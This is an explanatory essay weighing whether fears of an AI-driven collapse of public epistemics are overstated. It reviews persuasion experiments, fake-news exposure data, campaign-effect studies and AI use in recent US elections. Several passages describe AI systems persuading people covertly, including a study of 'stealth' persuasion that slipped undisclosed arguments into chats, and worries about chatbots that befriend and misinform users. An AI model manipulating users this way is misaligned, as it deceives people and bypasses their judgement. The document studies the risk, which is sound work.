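# Is the AI-driven collapse of public epistemics overstated?

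## What the claim of collapse says and what would have to happen

Public epistemics is a society's ability to form accurate beliefs, reason about them and settle shared facts. It depends on the judgement of individuals and on newspapers, courts, schools and scientific bodies, because people can check only a tiny part of what they believe. Since late 2022, when chatbots such as ChatGPT brought generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) to a mass audience, many researchers, journalists and technology executives have warned that AI could damage this ability. Some foresee an epistemic collapse, meaning a large, lasting and hard-to-reverse loss of it. Other researchers think the warnings repeat old fears about new media and exaggerate how easily people change their minds.

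*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) defines what is at risk as humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well, together with the health of its information environment. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, describes it more plainly as how people collectively share and process information and work out what to trust. Both definitions describe a property of societies. A country can have many badly informed citizens and still correct its mistakes, as long as enough people accept the findings of its courts, statisticians and reporters.

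### Falsehood, distrust and lost referees

Warnings of collapse often conflate three predictions. The first is that people will believe more falsehoods, such as that a vaccine causes a disease it does not cause. The second is that people will stop trusting anything, so that a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe changes no minds because anyone can call it fake. The third is that people will lose shared ways of settling disputes, with each camp checking claims against its own sources and rejecting the other's.

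Each of these can happen without the others. A person who trusts nothing may hold few false beliefs, but also few true ones. A public that is wrong about the unemployment rate can correct its mistake within a month if it still accepts the same statistics office. The loss of shared referees is the most serious of the three because it prevents the other two from being repaired. *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* gives the example of Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. According to the essay, it works because users who disagree about facts still mostly agree about what counts as evidence.

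The same author separates epistemic "disruption", which is manageable turbulence, from collapse, a systemic breakdown of how humanity decides what is true. The essay puts the chance of collapse at 70% during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI would compress many decades of progress into a few years. In a later note, the author called much of the language overly dramatic and claimed only 30% confidence in the specific arguments. A commenter replied that societies already cope with enormous gaps in knowledge, since people tend to be wrong about things where their mistakes do them little harm. Many deny evolution, but hardly anyone is mistaken about which side of the road to drive on. That is a good reason to expect a limit to any decline in practical matters, but it is less reassuring about politics, where a false belief also has almost no consequences for the individual voter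 who holds it.

A decline becomes hard to reverse when it feeds itself. Forethought's *AI for epistemics* describes a loop in which good information and reasoning tools help people recognise other good tools, while bad ones make other bad tools harder to spot. Cults work this way when they cut members off from relatives who ask questions. Forethought also expects forces that push back, and thinks AI could leave public epistemics much better or much worse than before. So anyone who predicts collapse needs to show both a harm and a mechanism that stops society from recovering, because without that mechanism, a fall of a few points in trust in the news is a modest decline.

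### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026) says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the difference is that a persuader offers reasons the other person can inspect and reject. Felix Simon studies the social effects of AI at Oxford and is one of the best-known sceptics about collapse.

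Scholars define persuasion differently. Druckman (2021), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, starts from a definition that requires intent, success and some freedom for the person persuaded. By that standard, a chatbot that misinforms a user by accident has not persuaded anyone, though it has added to misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not its maker intends to deceive). Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an essay for Forethought, uses a much broader definition that includes lies, true but selective facts, emotional pressure and changing what people think others believe. It leaves out only crude force and crude payment. Part of the disagreement between the two sides comes from this difference in definition. Most experiments measure how one text conversation affects an opinion, which is a small part of what Linch fears.

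Persuasion can also improve beliefs. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence for it. If he is right, a very persuasive AI need not be dishonest. An experiment that finds large changes of opinion therefore measures persuasive power. Whether that power damages public epistemics depends on whether the arguments are true and on who chooses which facts to leave out.

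### The chain from content to changed opinion

Suppose a state runs an influence operation (a coordinated covert campaign to shift opinion) and uses AI to spread a false story in another country. To do large-scale harm, it has to make the content, get it to people, and hold their attention. Those people then have to accept the story, and their new view has to last until it matters, say until election day, without opposing messages cancelling it.

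The idea is older than AI. The social psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into twelve steps, from exposure to the message to new habits. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, *Information-Processing Paradigm*, each step depends on success at all the earlier ones. Losses multiply, so the share of people who complete all twelve steps is usually smaller than the share who get past the hardest one. If 80% of the people who reached each step got past it, about 7% would complete all twelve.

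A simple product captures the shorter chain:

Average shift in opinion = R × H × A × L × (1 − C)

Here R is the share of the public that the content reaches, and H is the share of those people whose attention it holds. A is the average change of opinion among people who pay attention, L is the share of that change that lasts, and C is the share of the lasting change that opposing messages cancel. The amount of content produced has no term of its own, because a post that nobody sees changes no opinions. Cheaper production matters only if it changes one of these terms.

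In an example with invented numbers, the campaign reaches a fifth of the public (R = 0.2) and one in ten of those people pays attention (H = 0.1). Each of them moves by 10 points on a 0–100 scale (A = 10), which is about the average that Simon reports from a British study of conversations with chatbots. Four-tenths of the change lasts, and opponents cancel half of that. The public moves by 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04 points. An AI twice as persuasive would move it by 0.08. If H stayed at 0.1 but every other fraction were 1, so that the message reached everybody, lasted forever and met no opposition, the public would move by one point. The result can never be larger than the smallest fraction times A.

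Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divided persuasion into two steps, "receive" and "accept", and applied them to a real case. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73, or less than 1%, had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. The researchers assumed that 5% of the people who talked to the chatbot would be won over for the long run, as in their survey experiment. If 130 million American adults saw the same advertisement, about 1.1 million would talk to the chatbot and about 57,000 votes would change. Even if the chatbot persuaded everyone who talked to it, it would win only those 1.1 million. Participation was also low in the midterm campaign that Tadepalli (2026) cites in *Where is all the AI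 persuasion?*, where 1.7% of the voters whom the campaign texted answered its chatbot. Still, a small average effect can matter, because 57,000 votes in the right places could decide a close election.

Multiplying the factors is a rough method because it treats them as independent when they are linked. People who choose to talk politics with a machine, for example, may be easier or harder to persuade than everyone else. Opposing messages also don't always cancel each other out. Druckman describes research in which they do, and other research in which the clash makes people think harder and side with the argument they find stronger. A new technology could also raise several factors at once, which is the possibility that worries people most about AI assistants.

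### Harms that skip the chain

Knowing that convincing fakes exist may be enough to make people lose trust, even if they never believe one. A person caught on tape can then benefit by dismissing the genuine recording as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, grant that limited evidence suggests the tactic can work for politicians. They add that it does not depend on AI, since Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before the current tools existed. In their view, its success depends more on partisanship and prior trust in the accused.

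Reliance on one assistant bypasses parts of the chain in a different way. The user starts the conversation, so the assistant doesn't have to reach them or win their attention, and they may never see opposing messages because they look nowhere else. Nobody has to intend to persuade. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for people handing over to an AI system the work of forming and keeping their beliefs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds a danger for society as a whole, an epistemic "monoculture" that favours particular ways of framing problems and weighing evidence. Some errors offset one another when people consult many sources, but millions of people who ask the same system share its errors. The abstract of *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that durable change in public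 opinion will stay difficult, but it also lists the risk that states embed their preferred narratives in AI among the technology's larger effects.

### How to read an effect size

Persuasion studies report results in several units, and an invented example shows how these units relate. A researcher asks 1,000 people how much they support a new tram line, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The average is 50 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 25, so about two-thirds of people give answers between 25 and 75. The researcher then randomly gives half of them a chatbot that argues for the tram whenever the conversation turns to transport, and the other half an ordinary chatbot. A month later, the first group averages 52 and the second still averages 50.

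The effect is 2 points on the 0–100 scale. Dividing by the standard deviation (SD) of 25 gives 0.08 SD, which can be compared with results from studies that used other scales. If everyone above 50 counts as a supporter, support rises from 50% to about 53%. The size of that rise depends on how many people start near 50, so the same 2 points would add fewer supporters for a tram that nearly everyone already liked.

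All of these numbers are effects of assignment, meaning averages over the whole group of 500, including people who never mentioned transport and so never heard the argument. If the chatbot raised the tram with only 250 of them, the effect among the 250 it reached is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points, or 0.16 SD, assuming its hidden instruction changed nothing for the other 250. Those other 250 might not have moved by 4 points if the subject had come up.

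Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, made the same calculation for stealth persuasion, in which an AI slips undisclosed arguments into conversations about other things. The effect of assignment was 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. Assignment raised the share of people who received the argument by 51 percentage points, and the effect among those reached was 0.068 SD.

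Their study was a field experiment, where people may or may not encounter the treatment in ordinary life. In a survey experiment, researchers pay participants to see a message or talk with an AI, which often argues openly for a position. Exposure is guaranteed, so R and H are close to 1 and the study measures little besides A. A large effect in a survey experiment and a tiny one in a field experiment can therefore both be correct.

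### The two positions

The sceptics hold that attention and trust limit influence, and that AI supplies neither. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce before generative AI, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small, vocal group consumes most of it, seeking it out because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Everyone else gets news mainly from a few familiar outlets and practises source discounting, giving less weight to claims from sources that seem unreliable or self-interested. By their estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable content for the balance to shift towards misleading content. They wrote mostly about rich democracies, and they set aside as speculative the idea of chatbots that befriend people and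 then misinform them. In his 2026 essay, Simon concedes much more about the technology, accepting that AI persuades people in experiments. He calls this the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a settled view is harder still.

The worried side replies that AI differs in kind from the media behind the sceptics' evidence. AI can answer objections, which a leaflet cannot do, and it does so more cheaply than a human canvasser. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that it now beats expert human persuaders in text conversations. The models are also improving. Chen and colleagues found rough parity with campaign advertisements in 2025, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models do better than the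 advertisements. Source discounting may fail here too. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) hypothesises that the qualities that make an assistant useful also let its claims past the mental checks people usually apply. Yang and colleagues add that persuasion, dependence on AI for thinking, and feedback loops between people and AI systems probably amplify one another, so studying any one alone would understate the total effect. Linch expects AI to surpass the best human persuaders, perhaps soon, and fears that it could spread false beliefs just when people most need to reason well about AI itself. Linch also admits that the laboratory results have so far left the real world mostly unaffected. The sceptics attribute that gap to a lasting scarcity of attention and trust, while Linch thinks it reflects the limits of today's systems and that better ones could close it.

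## How much false content people see and how they judge it

Nearly all the evidence behind the sceptical view predates capable AI. The main studies of exposure cover 2016 to 2021, when people still wrote the false stories themselves, and the main studies of persuasion tested television advertisements, leaflets, phone calls and doorstep conversations. These studies provide a baseline for judging whether AI makes things worse.

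### A small and concentrated audience

Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, measured how much time Americans spent on fake news between January 2016 and December 2018. They used panels, groups of people who let a research company record what they watch and which sites they visit. One panel of about 100,000 people covered television, another covered time on websites and phone apps, and a third recorded each page that 60,000 to 90,000 desktop users visited and the page that led to it.

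The average adult spent about 460 minutes a day on media, and about 400 of those minutes had nothing to do with news. Television news took 54 minutes and online news just under 10. Fake news took about 40 seconds a day, which was 0.15% of all media time and roughly 1% of news time.

"Fake news" here meant time spent on any of 98 websites, including Breitbart, that researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan. This method inflates the figure by counting accurate articles on those sites as fake, but also deflates it by counting false claims on mainstream sites and cable channels as ordinary news. It also misses falsehoods typed directly into Facebook posts without a link, because the researchers used the links people followed to estimate what they saw while scrolling. Stricter definitions of fake news barely changed the result, but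 a stricter list of websites still leaves out falsehoods that appear elsewhere.

Other researchers used different lists and compared the bad content against different totals. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work, and the table gives three of the results it cites.

| What researchers counted | How much people saw on average | Who saw it |
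|---|---|---|
| Visits to 490 untrustworthy websites, US, around the 2016 election | 5.9% of visits to news sites | The fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits |
| Links to untrustworthy sources on Twitter, 2016 campaign | 6.7% of the political links users saw | 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures |
| Extremist channels on YouTube, second half of 2020 | Fewer than 10% of viewers saw even one video | 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure |

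The percentages are much higher than 0.15% mainly because the denominators are smaller. Allen and colleagues divided by everything people watched and read, including films and sport, while the Twitter figure is a share of political links alone. The choice of denominator also explains much of the gap between the research and public alarm. Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Both figures are correct, but newspapers mostly printed the first. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

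Because a small group sees most false content, a typical person sees even less than the average suggests. Among Twitter users, 1% accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts. Budak and colleagues think exposure is concentrated mainly because some people seek this content out. People who watch extremist channels on YouTube often arrive through links on other sites or because they subscribe, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led users to such channels. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users' total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites. In one large experiment, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their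 political attitudes did not measurably change.

The main argument of *Misinformation reloaded?* is that if demand limits how much false content people see, producing more of it adds little. The evidence for this is good for the United States and fairly good for western Europe, where untrustworthy sites received between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the countries compared. Evidence from elsewhere is thin. Budak and colleagues expect higher exposure in countries with weak or censored news media, and platforms do less to limit it there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent on false or misleading content went to countries outside the United States. Researchers measuring exposure also rarely see what people scroll past in phone apps, which is a serious gap because people use social media mostly on phones.

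### True stories that mislead

Jennifer Allen, who led the fake-news study, later led the work that most weakens the reassurance people take from it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) asked what had made Americans on Facebook less willing to take a COVID-19 vaccine. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method. They showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some from mainstream outlets and some known to be false, and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of harm was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for your health. The researchers then used ratings from other participants and a language-processing model to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of the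 rollout. They combined each prediction with Facebook's count of how many people had seen the link. The experiments had 18,725 participants, and the estimates cover about 233 million US Facebook users, according to the abstract of a talk by Allen (2025), *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*.

Falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged did more damage per view than anything else, but they received only about 8 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. A single mainstream headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccine, received 54.9 million. According to a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre, the headline was from the *Chicago Tribune* and more than a fifth of Facebook's US users saw it. The article said that nobody yet knew the cause of death, but most people who scroll past a headline never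 open the article.

Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines lowered vaccination intentions 46 times as much as flagged falsehoods did. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* puts the drop at 2.3 percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers calculated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen this material.

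The 3 million estimate is much less certain than the ratio of 46. It assumes that the intentions people report just after reading a headline carry through to whether they get an injection weeks later, and many campaign effects disappeared at that step. The ratio depends mostly on the view counts, and an error that exaggerated persuasion for both kinds of story would largely cancel out.

The result supports the sceptics about outright falsehood, since hardly anyone saw it, but it undermines the inference that people who see little fake news are not misled. If misinformation includes misleading content as well as false content, lists of bad websites miss most of the harm. Allen and colleagues had already written in 2020 that public ignorance probably came more from ordinary news, or from people avoiding news, than from fake news.

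Discounting unreliable sources also helps least here. The *Tribune* is a reputable paper, so it was reasonable to give its stories normal weight. VaccineNation's summary of the study reports that a headline's source had no significant effect on how much it changed people's intentions. Someone can therefore mislead the public effectively by picking true but alarming facts from reputable outlets, and fact-checkers will usually have nothing to flag.

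### Small groups that can do great harm

An average of 40 seconds a day can also hide a minority who see much more false content. Allen and colleagues found that 1.97% of their desktop panel consumed more fake news than mainstream news, but most of those people read very little news of any kind. Only 0.7% of the panel also spent at least a minute a day on fake news. If that held for all of the roughly 250 million American adults, it would come to about 1.75 million people, a small share of the electorate but more than enough for a violent movement.

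Budak and colleagues cite research linking social media to hate crimes and civil unrest, and recommend that platforms and researchers measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they expect the real harm. Nobody has settled how much the content contributes to that harm. Heavy consumers of extremist videos on YouTube had often expressed hostile sexism or racial resentment beforehand, so some of them would hold the same views without it. But someone who already hates a minority may not act on that hatred until told that the minority poses an immediate threat.

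The averages used elsewhere in this debate are a poor guide to harm concentrated in small groups. A campaign that convinces one parent in a thousand not to vaccinate has almost no effect on national opinion, but if those parents live in the same few towns, their children can start a measles outbreak. Such an outbreak would not mean that public epistemics had collapsed, but it would still be a serious harm.

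### Why campaigns move so few votes

Even when a message reaches people, its effects on them are usually small, as political scientists have found over decades of research.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign. They ran an experiment in each of 29 weeks between March and November, with 34,000 participants in total. Each week, they randomly assigned Americans from a sample supplied by the polling company YouGov to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement, then asked them what they thought of the candidates and how they planned to vote. The 59 resulting comparisons cover attack and promotional advertisements, the primaries and the general election, and advertisements from candidates and outside groups.

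Among people who watched an advertisement, opinion of its target moved by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in twenty moving by one point. The effect on their voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

A small average effect could conceal large effects on particular people that cancel out. Coppock and colleagues designed their study to check for this and found little sign of it. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. Most of the variation between advertisements was no larger than chance would produce. These results bear on claims about targeting, because matching the message to the person helps only if people differ in what persuades them.

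The experiments measured the effect of one extra advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and the researchers say they can't tell how large the effect of a whole campaign is. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) note that the small effects of television advertising can accumulate enough to matter in a close race. They also found that it is hard to predict which advertisements will persuade, and that campaigns gain an advantage by testing them in experiments, but mostly if they have the money to show the most persuasive ones widely. Effects on actual votes look much the same as effects in surveys. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised digital advertisements by voting precinct, delivered more than 1.1 million impressions, and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

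Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, went further and concluded that the best estimate of this contact's persuasive effect is zero. They combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new studies run with Working America, a canvassing organisation. Where they could, they measured the effect on the people actually reached. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the earlier experiments averaged an effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.29 to 0.55. They estimated that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800, and at best one in 175. The new studies also averaged zero, although the voters in them had talked face to face with a trained canvasser.

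Other settings gave different results:

| When and where campaigns made contact | Average effect, in percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
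| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to party loyalty and competition between messages. In a general election, most voters learn nearly everything they want to know from a candidate's party label. American voters' views on issues have also become more aligned with their party's in recent decades, so a fact about a candidate's policies rarely gives a Republican a reason to vote for a Democrat. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, and a ballot measure may have no party label, so a new argument can persuade more voters.

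Competition between messages matters because persuasion often works by making one consideration more prominent. A leaflet about hospitals can get a voter to think about hospitals. By late October, that voter has heard both sides on hospitals, taxes and immigration, already has these issues in mind, and has kept whatever information they cared about. An early leaflet works for a while because the voter hasn't yet heard the reply, but the effect fades once the campaign intensifies.

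Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out would not explain this result. The experiments randomised individual voters, and the other side had no way to answer only the people in the treatment group. If the contact had a real effect, the voters who received it would have moved relative to those who did not, even with opposing contact, and they didn't. Voters also don't seem to have had too many visits, since most had no other canvasser come to the door.

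Two of the exceptions bear on AI. The first is that campaigns did win votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put great effort into finding voters who would care. Working America ran early experiments to find such voters and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report in a summary for campaigners that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than ordinary targeting did. So persuadable voters exist in some places, but finding them took a lot of effort. The second exception is ballot measures, where people have weaker loyalties and know less. Many questions the public could get badly wrong, such as whether a new drug is safe or what a trade treaty says, are more like ballot measures than presidential races. The near-zero result is therefore strong evidence that votes for president are hard to change,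 but much weaker evidence about everything else.

### How people check what they are told

Some psychologists think this resistance goes deeper than party politics. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) make an evolutionary argument. Learning from others is very useful, but it exposes people to deception. If listeners believed everything, liars would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile, and communication would break down. Since humans still talk to each other constantly, they must have ways of filtering what they hear. Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote both that paper and *Misinformation reloaded?*, extended the argument to propaganda, advertising and rumour in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he argues that people are much less gullible than others think.

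In this theory, people use several cues to judge a claim. They compare it with what they already believe, so an implausible claim needs better support. They consider the speaker's track record and whether the speaker is in a position to know. They also consider what the speaker stands to gain, which is why most of us trust a friend's opinion of a car more than the dealer's. Source discounting happens when the last two cues count against the speaker. The theory also predicts that people with no good reason to trust a source will tend to keep their existing opinions, and so miss many truths that they find surprising.

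Evidence on the track-record cue is encouraging. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) cites research in the United States and Europe in which ordinary people's trust in news outlets correlated strongly with fact-checkers' ratings of those outlets. The paper itself is a meta-analysis that pools results from 67 papers, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. In the typical experiment, people rated the accuracy of a mix of true headlines and headlines that fact-checkers had found false.

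Pfänder and Altay calculated discernment, which is the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. They also calculated scepticism bias, which is the average error on true news minus the average error on false news. Suppose people rate news from 0 to 1, and give false news an average of 0.36 and true news an average of 0.60. Discernment is 0.24. The right ratings were 0 for false news and 1 for true news, so the average errors are 0.36 and 0.40, and the bias is 0.04. A positive bias means that people doubted true news more than they believed false news.

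Pooled over all the studies, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 SD, a large gap, and 298 of 303 estimates were positive. In the studies with individual data, about 80% of participants rated true news as more accurate on average. Scepticism bias was smaller, at 0.32 SD, and about 59% of participants showed it. People told true from false equally well whether or not a story suited their politics, but they doubted stories that favoured the other side much more, true or false.

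The bias could matter more than its size suggests because true news is so much more common than false news. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 news stories, ten of them false, in line with the 1% that Allen and colleagues found. If she believes three in ten of the false stories and rejects three in ten of the true ones, she will believe three false stories and reject 297 true ones. Eliminating her errors on false stories would fix three mistakes, while reducing her errors on true stories by a tenth would fix about 30. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to accept reliable news than from teaching them to suspect unreliable news. Some media literacy tips, fact-checks and educational games may lower belief in false news by making people doubt news in general.

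The count treats all errors as equal, but disbelieving a true story about a football transfer is harmless, while believing that a vaccine causes infertility can do a lot of harm. Still, judging by the numbers, if AI damages public epistemics, it could do so more easily by increasing people's existing distrust than by making them credulous.

### Where the cues could fail

Pfänder and Altay acknowledge a weakness in their meta-analysis: nearly all the studies took their false headlines from fact-checking sites, and fact-checkers choose which claims to check. Three papers, covering 10,170 Americans, instead used headlines collected automatically from media outlets as they appeared and rated by participants soon afterwards. Discernment was lower in those studies, and the scepticism bias reversed, so that people believed false headlines more readily than they doubted true ones. Those headlines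 are probably closer to what people ordinarily see. The scepticism bias also almost vanished in studies that used a seven-point rating scale instead of a four-point one. The finding that people can tell true from false is still well supported, but the claim that they err towards doubt is much less so.

Participants also knew that they were judging accuracy, whereas people scrolling through a feed are usually looking for something else and may use their skills less. Pfänder and Altay respond that in ordinary life people mostly protect themselves by staying with sources they know, so they seldom need to judge a strange headline. That fits the exposure data. It also fits the more awkward finding that showing participants a headline's source made no significant difference to discernment. The vaccine study likewise found that the source didn't matter. Source discounting seems to work when people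 choose where to get their news, but to do much less once they see a story, so it offers little help when a story arrives through a channel they already use.

Repetition makes statements seem truer, which raises another difficulty for the theory. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, and found that repeated statements seemed truer each time, which psychologists now call the illusory truth effect. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found in 2018 that seeing a fake news headline just once made people rate it as slightly more accurate later, even when it carried a warning label, although repetition had no effect on wildly implausible claims such as that the Earth is a perfect square. Familiarity is a cue unrelated to the speaker's honesty, and someone with a lot of money or many automated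 accounts can manufacture it.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a large pooled analysis of 31 American experiments, measured people's ability to tell true from false separately from their general tendency to call things true. Education made no significant difference to that ability, which suggests that schooling alone will not solve the problem. Sceptics argue that most people see too little false content for repetition to make it familiar. Budak and colleagues note that media effects may need sustained repetition to appear and tend to fade quickly. This argument fails for people who consume a lot of false content, and for false claims repeated by politicians and television channels, which is how many falsehoods reach a mass audience.

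The last worry is that AI could weaken the cues people use to judge an unfamiliar story. Pfänder and Altay list these cues, which include the story's source, tone, picture quality, links and even fonts. The cues worked tolerably well because careless or dishonest publishers often produced sloppy and sensational pages. AI can now produce good prose with plausible references without the time and knowledge this used to take. People do no better than chance at detecting lies face to face, because the signs they look for are unreliable. If fluent writing no longer goes with careful reporting, judging an unfamiliar web page could become about as hard.

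*Misinformation reloaded?* accepts that looking professional affects a page's credibility, but doubts that AI will change much. Propagandists could already hire a decent writer or use Photoshop, and many chose not to. A crude meme can feel more authentic than a polished article, and a text that reads like a scientific paper is less fun to share. Most people also never see the propagandists' pages. This argument is reasonable for the mass audience of established outlets, and the spread of AI-made fakes is now documented.

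The theory is less convincing about people who have no outlet they trust. AI can copy tone, layout and references but not thirty years of accurate reporting, so it weakens surface cues while leaving reputation mostly intact. People who know which newspaper or doctor to believe still have their best defence, but people who search for an answer and judge whatever comes up have lost part of theirs. Judging plausibility protects them only from claims they find unlikely, and the scepticism that Pfänder and Altay measured disappeared when a headline agreed with the reader's politics. A false story that suits its reader and reads like careful journalism therefore passes most of the checks the theory describes.

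## What cheap AI-made content has done so far

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) was largely a forecast, because chatbots had been popular for less than a year when it was written. It addressed fears that AI would increase the amount of misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader. Since then, the United States has held two rounds of national elections, and investigators have exposed dozens of influence operations that used AI.

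### More content, better fakes and personal messages

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that demand, rather than the quantity available, limits the audience for misinformation. They support this by comparing countries. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. A new false story also adds little for someone who already believes the government lies, since the old stories support the same view.

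This is convincing about people who look for such material, but less convincing about people who come across it by accident, because volume can help an operator reach them. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, makes this point in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua. She says an operator can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past a platform's moderators. If she is right, cheap production can raise the share of the public that false content reaches.

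On quality, the sceptics argue that good fakes were already possible and that crude ones work well enough. When they wrote, cropped pictures and real photographs taken out of context gave fact-checkers more trouble than deepfakes (AI-made recordings of things people never said or did). But this argument assumes that a fake only has to fool readers. An editor also has to judge an article from an unknown freelancer, and if the editor accepts it, the outlet's regular readers will see it.

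Skeptics doubted that generative AI would make personalised political persuasion much more effective, because it does nothing to improve the advertising systems that campaigns use to reach particular people, and because a language model has no information about the person it writes for. Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* compares the fear of personalised persuasion with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that supposedly swung votes in 2016 with messages matched to personal data, an idea that later research largely debunked. The claim that models have no information about their users is out of date, because popular assistants now remember past conversations. The skeptics' conclusion has held up better. Simon reports that a large study by the UK's AI Security Institute traced chatbots' persuasiveness mainly to dense, informative arguments, with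 personalisation helping only a little. Few voters answered the campaign chatbots that texted them individually.

### The elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. In a large survey of AI researchers, 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) later concluded that other influences had mattered more than AI, above all politicians' willingness to lie and break norms.

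The American campaign fits their account. Voters saw plenty of AI-made images, but many were obvious jokes. Fortune (2024) described a video of Donald Trump riding a cat while holding an assault rifle, and a picture of Kamala Harris with a moustache and communist clothes. The best-known attempt to deceive was a robocall in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for a dollar, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact noted that the robocall stood out partly because nobody repeated the tactic. One of the major falsehoods of the final weeks, that immigrants were eating people's pets, did not depend on AI, because Trump repeated it in a televised debate.

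Simon and Altay base their conclusion on the lack of any visible AI effect and on what researchers already knew about campaigns. They cite an experiment that removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on their political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. If professional advertising on those platforms does so little, a homemade fake should do less. But 2024 was a weak test of AI's effect, because the tools were worse than today's and campaigns hardly used them.

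### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

By 2026 campaigns were using AI-generated advertisements a lot. The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising. Its researchers followed news reports, searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer and watched for AI visuals in the advertising they already monitored. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that they had found 33 advertisements by May and 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), published in mid-October, gives a total of $137 million, compared with about $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the total later reached at least $187 million, more than 3,000 times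 the 2024 figure.

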